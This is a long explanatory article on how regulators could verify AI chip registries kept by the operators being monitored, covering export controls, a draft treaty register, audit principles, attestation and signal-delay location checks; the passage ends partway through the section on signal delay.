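# How to verify AI chip registries kept by the companies being monitored

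## What a chip registry is for and why operators keep it

An AI chip registry lists the specialized processors that companies use to train and run AI models, with an identifier, location and status for each one. Proposals to limit AI development, and some trade controls already in force, depend on how much computing goes into one training run or how much a data center rents to customers from a particular country. An outsider cannot easily count computations, but chips are easier to count because they are expensive physical objects that need buildings, power and cooling. Most schemes for monitoring AI therefore begin by establishing which chips exist and where they are. However, the company with the best information about the chips is very often the one being supervised.

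The operator is the company or state body that runs the data center, keeps the registry and has to accept the monitoring. The verifier is the authority that checks the operator's claims, or an inspector acting for it. A covered chip is one that the operator must register and open to monitoring under the rules. A monitoring record is data about what a chip or group of chips did in a given period, such as a usage log or a hash of network traffic (a short value computed from the data that changes if anyone alters the data).

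### One entry and what hangs on it

Suppose an operator has registered 20,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100, a data-center processor that regulators and researchers often use as a unit of measurement. It keeps 10,000 at Site A and 10,000 at Site B. Each server holds eight chips and each rack holds five servers, so each site has 250 racks. One registry entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Use to the verifier |
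|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Serial number 1650-23-004417 | Separates this chip from the other 19,999 |
| Model | H100, 80 GB | Fixes how much computing the chip can do in an hour |
| Site | Site A | Fixes the building to visit and the law that applies |
| Rack | Rack 112, server 3, slot 5 | Lets an inspector walk to the chip |
| Status | In service | Rules out storage, repair and scrap |
| Monitoring device | M-112 | Ties the chip to the device that records activity in rack 112 |
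| Dates | Received 4 March 2025; installed 18 March 2025; moved from rack 87 on 9 June 2026 | Shows which records, before and after the move, concern this chip |

Suppose that device M-112 produces a monitoring record for 10 June 2026 showing 912 chip-hours of activity (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour). The verifier needs the registry to interpret that number. According to the registry, M-112 covers rack 112, which holds 40 chips in service, so 960 chip-hours were available that day and the rack was busy 95 percent of the time. All 40 chips are H100s, each capable of at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the day's work came to no more than about 3.2 × 10²¹ operations. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same per-chip figure,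 would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations. At the same rate of use, rack 112 alone would take about 300 days to reach that limit, and the whole of Site A would take a little over one day.

Each step of that reasoning depends on a registry field and fails if the field is wrong. If the rack actually holds B200s, a later Nvidia model, the same 912 chip-hours represent about 2.3 times as much computing, according to the performance ratings in the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). If eight of the 40 chips have failed, only 768 chip-hours were possible, and either the log is wrong or M-112 is recording chips that are not in the rack. If the date of the move is missing, the verifier will attribute to chip 004417 work that another chip did. In each case, the registry error changes what the monitoring record means, even though nobody has altered the record.

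### Four possible keepers

A manufacturer, a national regulator, an international body or the operator could keep the registry. The manufacturer has the best information about the start of a chip's life because it knows the serial number and the first buyer. It may hear of the chip again if the owner returns it under warranty or runs monitoring software such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, but it may not find out if the chip is resold or moved to another building. Some manufacturers are also operators. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and runs them in its own data centers, so having the manufacturer keep the registry would not remove the conflict of interest in that case.

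A regulator has legal authority and can compare import filings, license applications, the manufacturer's sales records and the operator's declarations. But its authority is limited to its own jurisdiction, and filings usually describe transactions. A regulator would therefore have a record of 800 chips being shipped to Site A, but not of one server being moved to the repair bench eighteen months later, unless the rules required one.

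An international body could track a chip across borders by matching its departure from one country's list with its arrival on another's. But most of the body's information would come from governments, which in turn get it from operators. Governments may also be slow to supply a complete list of their AI chips and addresses, because other states could use it to target the chips. Scher and colleagues, for example, favor gathering chips into declared facilities partly because other states could then more easily monitor them and, if necessary, disable them.

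That leaves the operator, whose advantage is that its own staff do the work. When a technician pulls a failed chip and fits a spare, two entries change, and at that moment nobody outside the building knows. If the invented operator replaces 2 percent of its chips a year (an assumed rate, for scale), that is 400 replacements, or about 100 in any 90 days, not counting servers that move from rack to rack. If a regulator receives a fresh copy every 90 days, its list will have up to 100 wrong identifiers by the end of each period. An official registry kept this way would in substance be a delayed copy of the operator's.

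The exception is a regime in which inspectors live on site. Inspectors who watch every repair can keep their own list of chips. The draft treaty would start this way, with continuing physical access to the chips. The arrangement is expensive and intrusive, and few operators or governments would accept it outside an emergency.

The operator needs an accurate list of its chips to bill customers, claim on warranties and insure the equipment. The greater danger is therefore that it hands over a different list from the one it uses, rather than that it doesn't know what it has. An unlisted chip, one that the operator holds but has not registered, can do work that nobody monitors. A false entry, with no matching chip or with a chip other than the one described, can hide that a chip has gone somewhere else. The operator might want either to stay under a legal threshold, to avoid the cost of monitoring,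 or to keep its capacity secret from competitors. Some discrepancies will be mistakes, which can be hard to distinguish from smuggling because a technician who swaps two servers and logs only one leaves much the same trace as a smuggler.

The proposal for such a registry is only a few years old. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) described a scheme in which chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model in their memory, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips to check whether the training had followed the rules. Shavit proposed a directory of who owned each chip so that inspectors would have a list to sample from. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, called for a registry of location as well as ownership. Inspectors need both, since knowing that a company owns 20,000 chips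 does not tell them where the chips are. No government has set up a registry of the kind these papers proposed.

### Export control: a rule about customers

Existing US export controls depend on some of the same information. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies that could not buy the chips could still rent time on them in other countries, such as Malaysia. The bureau responded with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule is binding even while the agency is still taking comments, which it is doing in this case until 19 January 2027.

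The rule sets its threshold in total processing performance, or TPP, a rating for a single chip:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers multiplied)

A multiply-accumulate step counts as two ordinary operations, which is why the formula has a 2. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The National Law Review gives 15,832, based on a slightly less rounded speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the chips in a group.

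A supplier now needs a license if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data center outside the United States that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a restricted company. A restricted company is one that has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. By the National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s or 334 B200s are enough to cross the threshold. The invented operator's 20,000 chips total about 317 million TPP. If both of its sites are abroad, it would cross the threshold by renting less than 4 percent of those chips to one Chinese company.

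Splitting the rental between linked data centers would not help either, because the threshold applies to their combined total. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centers" as facilities networked, including through digital links, to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If the customer uses 400 H100s at Site A and 400 at Site B, each site has about 6.3 million TPP, well below the limit, but the linked pair has 12.7 million, which exceeds it. Chips can also fall under the rule later without being moved. When a foreign data center begins to serve a restricted company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get authorization. Data centers that were already doing so had 90 days from the effective date to obtain a license.

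All of this assumes that somebody knows how many chips, and of what model, a rented service runs on. Yet the duties described in the published summaries are mostly to know the customer, and none amounts to an inventory of installed chips. The exporter must obtain and keep information about how the data center screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the Bureau will presume "knowledge" of a forbidden use if the data center cannot or will not supply enough information.

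The nearest thing is a monthly report with a narrow scope. The rule requires a separate license for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but lifts that requirement for recipients with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent if the transactions are reported. A summary in the National Law Review (2026) lists what the report contains: the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, the export classification, the product name and stock code, the TPP, the quantity and the date of the transaction. It doesn't include serial numbers or the chips' positions within a site. The report would show that 800 H100s went to a named company in Malaysia in March, but not which individual chips they were or whether they were still there in June. Law firms also disagree about who must file it. Morrison Foerster puts the duty on the exporter, reexporter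 or transferor, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it on the US-headquartered recipient. This matters to a verifier because a report from the seller is evidence independent of the operator, while a report from the recipient may be the operator's own word.

Until recently, American regulations contained something closer to a registry. The Bureau of Industry and Security created the Data Center Validated End-User program in 2024 to let approved data centers receive chips without a separate license for each shipment. The Bureau's guidelines for the program, *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, required each approved company to submit a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February and August. It covered the quantities and types of chips that the company had bought, transferred and installed, and losses through damage, failure,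 relocation and resale. The company also had to inspect and inventory each shipment on arrival, keep its records for five years and cooperate with audits. The guidelines did not expressly require serial numbers, but a verifier could have compared consecutive reports and asked the company about any differences.

The November rule abolished the program, along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme of January 2025. The accounting was a condition of a status that no longer exists, so the requirement presumably lapsed too. It is doubtful that much was lost in practice, because the guidelines in this form date from the Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau says it never enforced. Still, the new rule makes liability depend on how much hardware serves a given customer, so it is a little odd that it arrived together with the removal of the one provision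 that asked data centers to account for their hardware twice a year.

The rule's legal basis is also open to argument. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had earlier advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service, and had supported a bill to give it the authority it now appears to assert.

### A treaty: a register of chips

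The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), goes much further. It is only a proposal. No state has signed it or is negotiating over it, and Scher and colleagues say the political will does not yet exist. They want a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress toward superintelligence, by which they mean AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The coalition would do this by limiting training runs, and those limits depend on knowing where the chips are.

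Article V of the draft sets out the register requirement. Each state would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find its covered chip clusters, move them into declared facilities, and submit a list of them to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. The list would have to give the location, type and quantity of all the AI chips in those clusters, their "serial or other unique identifiers where available", and their interconnects (the links between chips). Each state would then have to submit an updated register at least every 90 days and give separate advance notice of planned transfers.

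A covered chip cluster is any set of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, provided that the chips are in the same place, have links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together over a network. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. The computing limit is 253,184 TPP, about one forty-seventh of the Commerce threshold. The Commerce threshold measures what a data center provides to restricted customers, while the treaty limit applies to any chips, whoever uses them. Each of the invented operator's 500 racks would be a covered cluster on its own.

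The limit of 16 is based on training time. At a realistic but optimistic rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, where the draft starts to require approval, and two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴. Someone who stayed just under the limit could therefore break the rules with small training runs, but large ones would be impractically slow. In mid-2025 that many H100s cost about half a million dollars, so few private individuals would have to register any chips.

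Under this draft, the state submits the register to the inspectorate. This resembles registry-keeping by an international body, but the state still has to collect the information. Scher and colleagues expect governments to require reports from owners, consult distributors' sales records and interview technicians. Sales records will supply quantities and types, but a government will mostly have to ask the operator for each chip's current rack, its interconnects and the serial numbers of recent replacements. Scher and colleagues also note that self-declaration has a respectable history in arms control. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 supplied inventories of their own capital ships. Chips, however, are harder to tell apart than battleships and can be swapped for spares overnight.

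Set beside the operator's entry, the three official lists look like this.

| | Monthly report under the Commerce rule | Validated End-User accounting | Register in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | In force since 19 November 2026 | Abolished by the same rule | Proposal |
| Identifier | Product name and stock code | Type of chip only | Serial or other unique identifier, where available |
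| Place | Destination and end users | Facility | Location of the cluster |
| Changes after delivery | None | Loss, damage, failure, relocation, resale | Updated register |
| Monitoring device | None | None | None |
| Interval | Monthly | Twice a year | 90 days |

The row for the monitoring device is empty in every column. The draft treaty provides for monitoring of chip use, but its register has no field linking a chip to the device that monitors it. A verifier with a perfect copy of that register could count 20,000 chips but could not tell which 40 produced the record of 10 June. To find out, it would need the operator's registry, and would have to take the operator's word that M-112 is attached to rack 112.

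## What must be true for a registry to be reliable

The link between device M-112 and rack 112 is only one of the things a verifier would have to take on trust. What it wants to know in the end is whether the monitoring records it receives account for all the work that the operator's covered chips did. The records alone cannot settle this, because each one describes only the chips that produced it. The verifier has to infer the answer from four premises:

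1. At the last check, every registry entry referred to a different real chip and described it correctly.
2. At the last check, every covered chip that the operator held had an entry.
3. Every monitoring record comes from the chip, or group of chips, to which the registry assigns it, and no period is missing.
4. The registry truthfully records every change since the last check.

Therefore, the monitoring records cover all the operator's covered computing.

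Suppose a covered chip was running yesterday. If the operator held it at the last check, it had an entry then (premise 2). If it arrived later, the operator has since added one (premise 4). The entry gives the chip's model, place and status correctly (premises 1 and 4), so the verifier knows which records to expect from the chip. Those records have no gaps and come from that chip (premise 3). The same reasoning applies to every other chip the operator holds.

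Published proposals divide the problem similarly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. To check for undeclared uses, a verifier must account for the activity of known data centers and rule out hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. The four premises concern only undeclared uses. Even if all four are true, 912 recorded chip-hours may have gone into a forbidden training run, and a verifier would have to examine what the chips computed to find out.

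Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets the verifier confirm that the registry is correct, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. The verifier calculates the unexplained chip-hours by subtracting the explained ones from the total, so the total must be right. The invented operator's 20,000 listed chips have 480,000 chip-hours available each day. If the verifier can explain 475,000 of them, the remaining 5,000 are about what 208 chips could do in a day, which may look tolerable. But if the operator also has 1,000 unlisted chips, they add 24,000 chip-hours a day that the verifier never included in the total.

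### Dropping one premise at a time

In each of the following cases, three of the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Without premise 1, an entry can be wrong about a real chip. Suppose the registry lists 400 chips at Site A as "failed, awaiting return to manufacturer", but they are running in a storeroom with no monitoring devices. All of the operator's chips have entries, the records that arrive are genuine, and nothing has changed since the last check. But the verifier doesn't expect records from failed chips, so it doesn't notice that these chips send none.

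Without premise 2, the registry can omit chips even if every entry is correct. For example, the operator could have correct entries and complete records for 20,000 chips, but have another 1,000 in a rented building that it never registered.

Premise 3 fails if someone has connected M-112 to rack 113, which already has its own device. Both devices then record rack 113's activity. The registry is right about every chip, but the verifier attributes rack 113's activity to rack 112 and has no information about what rack 112's 40 chips were doing.

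Premise 4 matters because a check verifies the registry only for the day it takes place. Suppose inspectors examine every chip in the operator's possession on 1 March and find no errors. On 2 March the operator receives 1,000 new chips and installs them without registering them. The registry is now missing 1,000 chips, even though the inspection was accurate.

### Existence and completeness

Financial auditors face much the same problem with a company's accounts, and they have established names for the first two premises. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It sets out the claims that managers make, openly or by implication, when they present financial statements. "Existence" is the claim that the company's assets and liabilities exist at a given date, and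 "completeness" is the claim that the statements include every transaction and account they should.

Premise 2 is a completeness claim. Premise 1 includes an existence claim but requires more, since an entry that describes a B200 as an H100 does refer to a real chip. Auditors would treat that mistake as closer to a valuation error, and valuation is a separate claim in the standard. The standard also includes a claim that the company holds or controls the rights to its assets. A chip registry needs a rule about rights too, because the operator may lease some chips from a finance company and house others that belong to a customer. Unless the rules specify whether ownership or possession counts, two companies may both register the same chip, or each may leave it for the other to register.

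An operator that wants to deceive will more often leave chips off the registry than add chips it does not have, because each registered chip brings inspections and restrictions. Checking that the registry includes every chip is therefore harder and more important than checking that the listed chips exist. The incentive is usually the opposite for financial assets. A company that wants to impress investors gains by claiming assets it does not have, so auditors take particular care to confirm that recorded assets exist.

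Some evidence supports more than one claim. ACCA, a professional body for accountants, notes that when auditors confirm that sales took place, they also gain some assurance that the money customers owe is real. Similarly, a monitoring record that only chip 004417 could have produced is evidence that the chip exists, but it provides no evidence about whether the operator has other chips.

Sampling has the same limit. Suppose an inspector picks 500 of the 20,000 entries at random and looks for the chips. If 1,000 entries are false, the sample should include about 25 of them, and the inspector will very probably discover that something is wrong. But if every entry is correct and the operator has 1,000 unlisted chips, the inspector will find all 500 chips where they should be. Even checking all 20,000 entries would not reveal the unlisted chips, because they have no entries to check. An operator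 with chips to hide therefore has a good reason to keep the rest of its registry accurate.

An auditor cannot detect omitted items by sampling the recorded ones, according to the PCAOB's sampling standard, *AS 2315*. The auditor has to sample from a source that includes the omissions. To find unrecorded sales, for example, the auditor can start with shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. An inspector checking a chip registry can likewise choose a server in the hall and look for its entry in the registry. This would expose an unlisted chip in that hall, but not one in a building the inspector doesn't know about. To find that chip, the verifier needs records from outside the operator.

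### Mistakes and deceptions

False entries and unlisted chips are the simplest errors, but a registry can also go wrong while containing the right number of chips.

| Error | Innocent cause | Deceptive use | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| False entry: no such chip, or a different one | A clerk enters an order before delivery, and the supplier cancels it | Conceal that a chip has gone to another building or buyer | The verifier expects records from a chip that isn't there and may accept invented ones |
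| Unlisted chip | Technicians take a delivery straight to a test bench | Run work that nobody monitors | No records arrive, and the verifier expects none |
| Duplicate: two entries for one chip | Two teams register the same delivery | Show inspectors one chip twice while another works elsewhere | The verifier overestimates the chip-hours available at the declared site |
| Swapped identity: chips have each other's identifiers | A technician returns two repaired servers to the wrong racks | Pass off a B200 as an H100 | The verifier credits work to the wrong chip, and miscounts operations if the models differ |
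| Stale status | Nobody closes the repair ticket | Keep working chips on the list as failed | The verifier expects no records from a chip that is running |
| Wrong record link | An electrician plugs a monitoring device into the next rack | Record a harmless rack in place of one that is training a model | One group's activity appears under another group's name |

Errors can also cancel out in the totals. Suppose the operator moves 1,000 chips from Site B to an undeclared building and registers 1,000 invented serial numbers in their place. The registry still has 20,000 entries, which matches the number of chips the operator bought. Comparing totals would not reveal the 1,000 false entries or the 1,000 unlisted chips, so the verifier has to check individual chips against their entries.

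Whether an error is innocent also affects how the verifier should respond. The PCAOB says that an auditor who finds fraud must ordinarily consider wider implications than one who finds a mistake. If a technician forgot to close one repair ticket, the inspector can correct the entry and perhaps look at other repairs from that week. If the operator deliberately listed a working chip as failed, every statement that depends on the operator's word becomes doubtful, including statements about chips the inspector has not examined.

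### How many missing chips matter

No registry of 20,000 chips will be perfect, so the verifier has to decide how much error it can accept. For unlisted chips, it can estimate the work that might escape monitoring:

Unmonitored operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real workload achieves. Suppose the operator has 1,000 unlisted chips and runs them for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Assume a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is the H100's 16-bit speed rounded up slightly, and a utilization of 40 percent:

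1,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about three times the MIRI draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. It is also more than three-quarters of the computing that went into DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, which Scher and colleagues put at about 4 × 10²⁴. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction. Hidden chips with poor connections might reach only 20 percent utilization, which would halve the result. But Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers in their cost estimates. An H100 processes 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so under those assumptions the same 1,000 chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

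Laws already enacted use higher limits. California's law on frontier AI, in effect since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York and Illinois have adopted the same figure, while the EU AI Act uses 10²⁵ for its rules on general-purpose models, as reported in Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). These laws impose duties on developers, such as publishing safety frameworks, but do not forbid training above the limit or set up chip registries. A regulator could still use a registry to look for undeclared training runs, and the limits determine how accurate the registry would have to be.

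| Rule | Limit | Time for 1,000 unlisted chips to reach it | Unlisted chips needed to reach it within 90 days | As a share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, approval and monitoring | 10²² operations | 7 hours | 4 | 0.02% |
| MIRI draft, prohibition | 10²⁴ operations | 29 days | 322 | 1.6% |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 289 days | About 3,200 | 16% |
| California, New York and Illinois | 10²⁶ operations | 7.9 years | About 32,000 | 161% |
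| MIRI draft, unmonitored chips in one cluster | 16 H100s | At once | 17 | 0.09% |
| Commerce rule, if all the chips serve restricted companies | 12 million TPP | At once | 758 | 3.8% |

The number of missing chips that a verifier can tolerate therefore varies by a factor of about 8,000 between the lowest and highest training limits. The limits in the last two rows depend on capacity rather than time, so the operator would exceed them even if it ran the chips for only an afternoon. A verifier could tolerate more missing chips under other regimes. Baker and colleagues aimed to oversee uses of thousands of chips over several months, and 1,000 chips for 90 days would be at or below the bottom of that range. Under the abolished AI Diffusion Rule, a country could import 790 million TPP, roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion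 Framework*. An error of 1,000 chips would have been 2 percent of that quota and would probably not have mattered unless the country had nearly used up its quota.

Losing track of 1,000 chips, or 5 percent of an operator's registry, can matter much more than a 5 percent error in a financial balance, because the operator can use all of the missing chips for a single training run that the rules forbid. An investor who overestimates a balance by 5 percent is only slightly wrong about what the company is worth. The PCAOB does give an example in which an auditor can tolerate a misstatement of $50,000 in a balance of $1 million. But the auditor sets that amount by asking how much error would make the financial statements materially wrong, so the example does not establish a general 5 percent allowance.

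Allowing a fixed percentage error becomes more dangerous as operators grow, because the same percentage lets them hide more chips. An operator with a million chips could hide 1,000 of them within an error of 0.1 percent. For a ban on training runs above a certain size, the verifier should set its tolerance as a number of chips and then work out the percentage.

The verifier would do better to limit the number of chip-hours that could have gone unmonitored than the percentage of wrong registry entries, especially when the errors are not missing chips. If the operator replaces 1,000 of its 20,000 chips with identical spares after they fail and forgets to update the serial numbers, 5 percent of its entries are wrong. The verifier would have a harder time tracing individual chips and would want to know where the old ones went, but the monitoring devices still record the same racks and the same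 amount of computing, so no extra work has escaped monitoring. If the devices covering the 10,000 chips at Site B stop recording for nine days, the registry may be perfect, but 2.16 million chip-hours go unmonitored, as many as if 1,000 chips had been missing from the registry for 90 days.

Unlisted chips could also take a training run over the 10²⁶ limit by joining registered ones. The objection seems right about this limit because 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach it by themselves. But at the assumed rate, the operator's 20,000 registered chips would perform 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 142 days, just under the limit. If 1,000 unlisted chips joined the same run, the true total would be 1.03 × 10²⁶. Fewer than 400 would be enough to exceed the limit. The extra chips would have to be connected to the others but might not have to be in the same building. Scher and Thiergart warn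 that distributed training, which spreads one run over several sites, could allow facilities with around 5,000 chips each to carry out a large run together.

The margin also matters for the Commerce rule. If the operator openly rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company, it provides about 11.1 million TPP, and about 60 more chips would put it over the threshold. The verifier's tolerance for this operator should then be below 60 chips, or 0.3 percent of the registry, not the 3.8 percent in the table.

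Finally, each site needs a smaller tolerance for missing chips than the operator as a whole. The PCAOB advises that the tolerable error for part of an account should ordinarily be smaller than for the whole, because errors in the other parts may add to it. Suppose the verifier is enforcing the draft treaty's prohibition, and the inspector at each site accepts up to 300 missing chips because 300 chips could not perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. The operator could then hide 600 chips across its two sites, enough to reach the limit in 48 days. In a country with 50 operators, seven missing chips at each would be enough to reach it within 90 days, if the operators could combine them in one run.

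## Proving that an entry refers to a real, particular chip

A verifier must be able to tell one chip from another before it can count missing chips. Totals can match even when some serial numbers are invented, so the verifier needs a way to connect each entry, such as 1650-23-004417, with exactly one piece of hardware.

### Four kinds of identity

An AI chip in a data center consists of several layers of hardware. The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. The manufacturer seals it in a package with its memory, and some packages, such as Nvidia's B200, contain two dies. The package sits on a board, and each of the invented operator's servers holds eight boards. A registry can use four kinds of identifier, which attach to different layers, so a repair may change one identifier but not another.

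| Identifier | Attached to | New box, same boards | New board with a new chip | Same chip on a new board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed label | Box or board | Box label changes | Changes | Changes |
| Serial number read by software | Memory on the board | Stays | Changes | Changes |
| Device key | Die | Stays | Changes | Stays |
| Physical fingerprint | Die, and perhaps its memory | Stays | Changes | Probably stays |

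Printed labels are the easiest identifiers to check and to fake. A technician who fits a new board can move the old board's label to the replacement, perhaps only to avoid the paperwork. The serial number in the board's memory is harder to alter, but the verifier receives it as plain text, and anyone who knows it can write a program that repeats it. Such identifiers aren't secret, either. In October 2026 the security company Lava reported finding more than 12,000 Nvidia chips through monitoring pages that their owners had left open to the internet. The pages showed model names and unique device identifiers without requiring a password, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

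A device key avoids this weakness because the secret stays inside the chip. Nvidia gives each of its data-center chips a digital certificate during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The certificate lets others verify the chip's signature without knowing its secret key. A physical fingerprint doesn't need a secret, because no two dies leave the production line exactly alike and software can measure some of the differences.

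If each entry contains several identifiers, the verifier can notice when they disagree. Suppose a technician replaces the board in rack 112, server 3, slot 5 and puts the old label on the new one. The label still matches the entry, but the new chip's key does not. The new chip needs its own entry, even though it does the same work in the same slot. A rule that accepts serial numbers alone, like the one in the MIRI draft treaty, could miss the swap.

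### How a chip attests

A verifier can test a device key from a distance through attestation, which has six steps:

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. This is the challenge, and it prevents the operator from replaying an old answer.
2. The chip measures itself by computing hashes of its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) and its settings.
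3. The chip signs the measurements and the random number together, using its device key.
4. The verifier checks the signature and then the certificate chain. The manufacturer's root key vouches for an intermediate key, which vouches for the key in this chip.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes that the manufacturer expects from approved firmware.
6. If everything agrees, the verifier concludes that a genuine chip with known firmware has just answered.

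The six steps establish that some genuine chip answered, but if the verifier doesn't check which one, a single chip could answer the challenges for a hundred entries. Each registry entry should therefore contain the chip's certificate, or a hash of it, and the verifier should accept an answer only if the answering chip's certificate matches the entry.

Nvidia offers a version of this process in Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for its data-center chips, which it now requires AI cloud companies outside the United States to install. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and the agent sends data on power, temperature, utilization and errors to Nvidia's cloud. It can read the server's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects.

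For attestation, the agent collects measurements from each chip, signed with the certificates on the device, and sends them to a separate Nvidia Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with Reference Integrity Manifests. These are files of expected values that Nvidia generates when it builds the chip's startup firmware. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard. The checks run daily or on demand.

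This design suits an operator checking its own chips, but a verifier would have to change two things. First, the verifier should get the results directly from Nvidia, or collect the signed measurements and check them itself. The results currently go to the operator, which can download them as a report and could edit it before handing it over. Second, the verifier would want to choose the random challenge, or at least know that the operator didn't choose it. Attestation normally includes such a challenge, but Nvidia doesn't mention one in its announcement of the service.

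Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of Nvidia chips: Hopper, which includes the H100, and its successors, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It offers attestation only for the two successors, so it would provide an inventory and a health report for the invented operator's 20,000 H100s but no signed proof of their identity.

The obstacle seems to be the service rather than the chips. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) describes keys stored on the chip, part of Nvidia's Confidential Computing system, as the current way to identify a chip remotely. The Nvidia white paper it cites on that system covers Hopper as well as Blackwell. A verifier might therefore be able to test the H100s' keys with other Nvidia software, but it would have to arrange this with the operator.

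### What a valid answer leaves open

Suppose the operator has replaced its H100s with chips that can attest, and all 20,000 pass today's check, each with the certificate listed in its own entry. The verifier then has good evidence that the registry contains no invented chips or duplicates. It can also rule out a B200 registered as an H100, because the two models have different certificates and reference values.

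The signed measurements describe a chip's firmware and settings, so they don't show where it is. The internet address from which an answer arrives is weak evidence of location. Lava's survey included 32 Nvidia B300s at Chinese addresses, but the company cautioned, according to The Vanguard USA, that traffic might pass through a proxy or tunnel in China while the hardware is somewhere else.

A valid attestation also doesn't show who is using a chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, distinguishes checking where a chip is, who has access to it and what it is doing. A valid attestation settles none of these, though the export rules that the paper mainly discusses depend on all three. The operator may have rented the chip to a customer and so not have exclusive use of it. The operator may also have borrowed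 the chip from another company to support a false entry during the check. Daily checks would make borrowing expensive, because the lender would have to do without the chip or share it.

Chips that are switched off cannot respond. If 2 percent of the operator's chips are in repair or storage on a given day, 400 entries will get no response. Most of these chips are probably where the operator says they are, but 400 unmonitored chips could reach the draft treaty's prohibited limit within 90 days, so the verifier can't ignore them. It could require every chip to respond at least once in a fixed period, and send an inspector to check any that don't.

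Attestation doesn't help with chips on which nobody has installed an agent, and Nvidia leaves it to users to deploy the agent on their own servers. If the operator has 1,000 unlisted chips in a rented building, those chips will not produce failed checks, because nobody will send them a challenge. Attestation therefore supports the claim that each entry describes a real chip, but not that the registry lists every chip.

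All of these conclusions assume that the device key is still inside the chip. Tee and Happel note that Nvidia did not design its Confidential Computing system to resist advanced physical attacks, and an operator has unlimited physical access to its own chips. An ordinary computer with a stolen key could impersonate a chip that is somewhere else or no longer exists. Stealing a key requires laboratory equipment and considerable skill, and 1,000 false entries would presumably require 1,000 keys, so this is a more realistic concern with a government than with a company trying to avoid paperwork.

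### Finding a chip by signal delay

A signed answer can tell the verifier roughly where a chip is if the verifier also times it. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer must have come from nearby:

Maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

The formula halves the time because the signal has to go out and come back. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, timed signals to a rented server containing a B200 and got a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds from the nearest measuring point:

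½ × 0.00079 seconds × 200,000 kilometers per second = 79 kilometers

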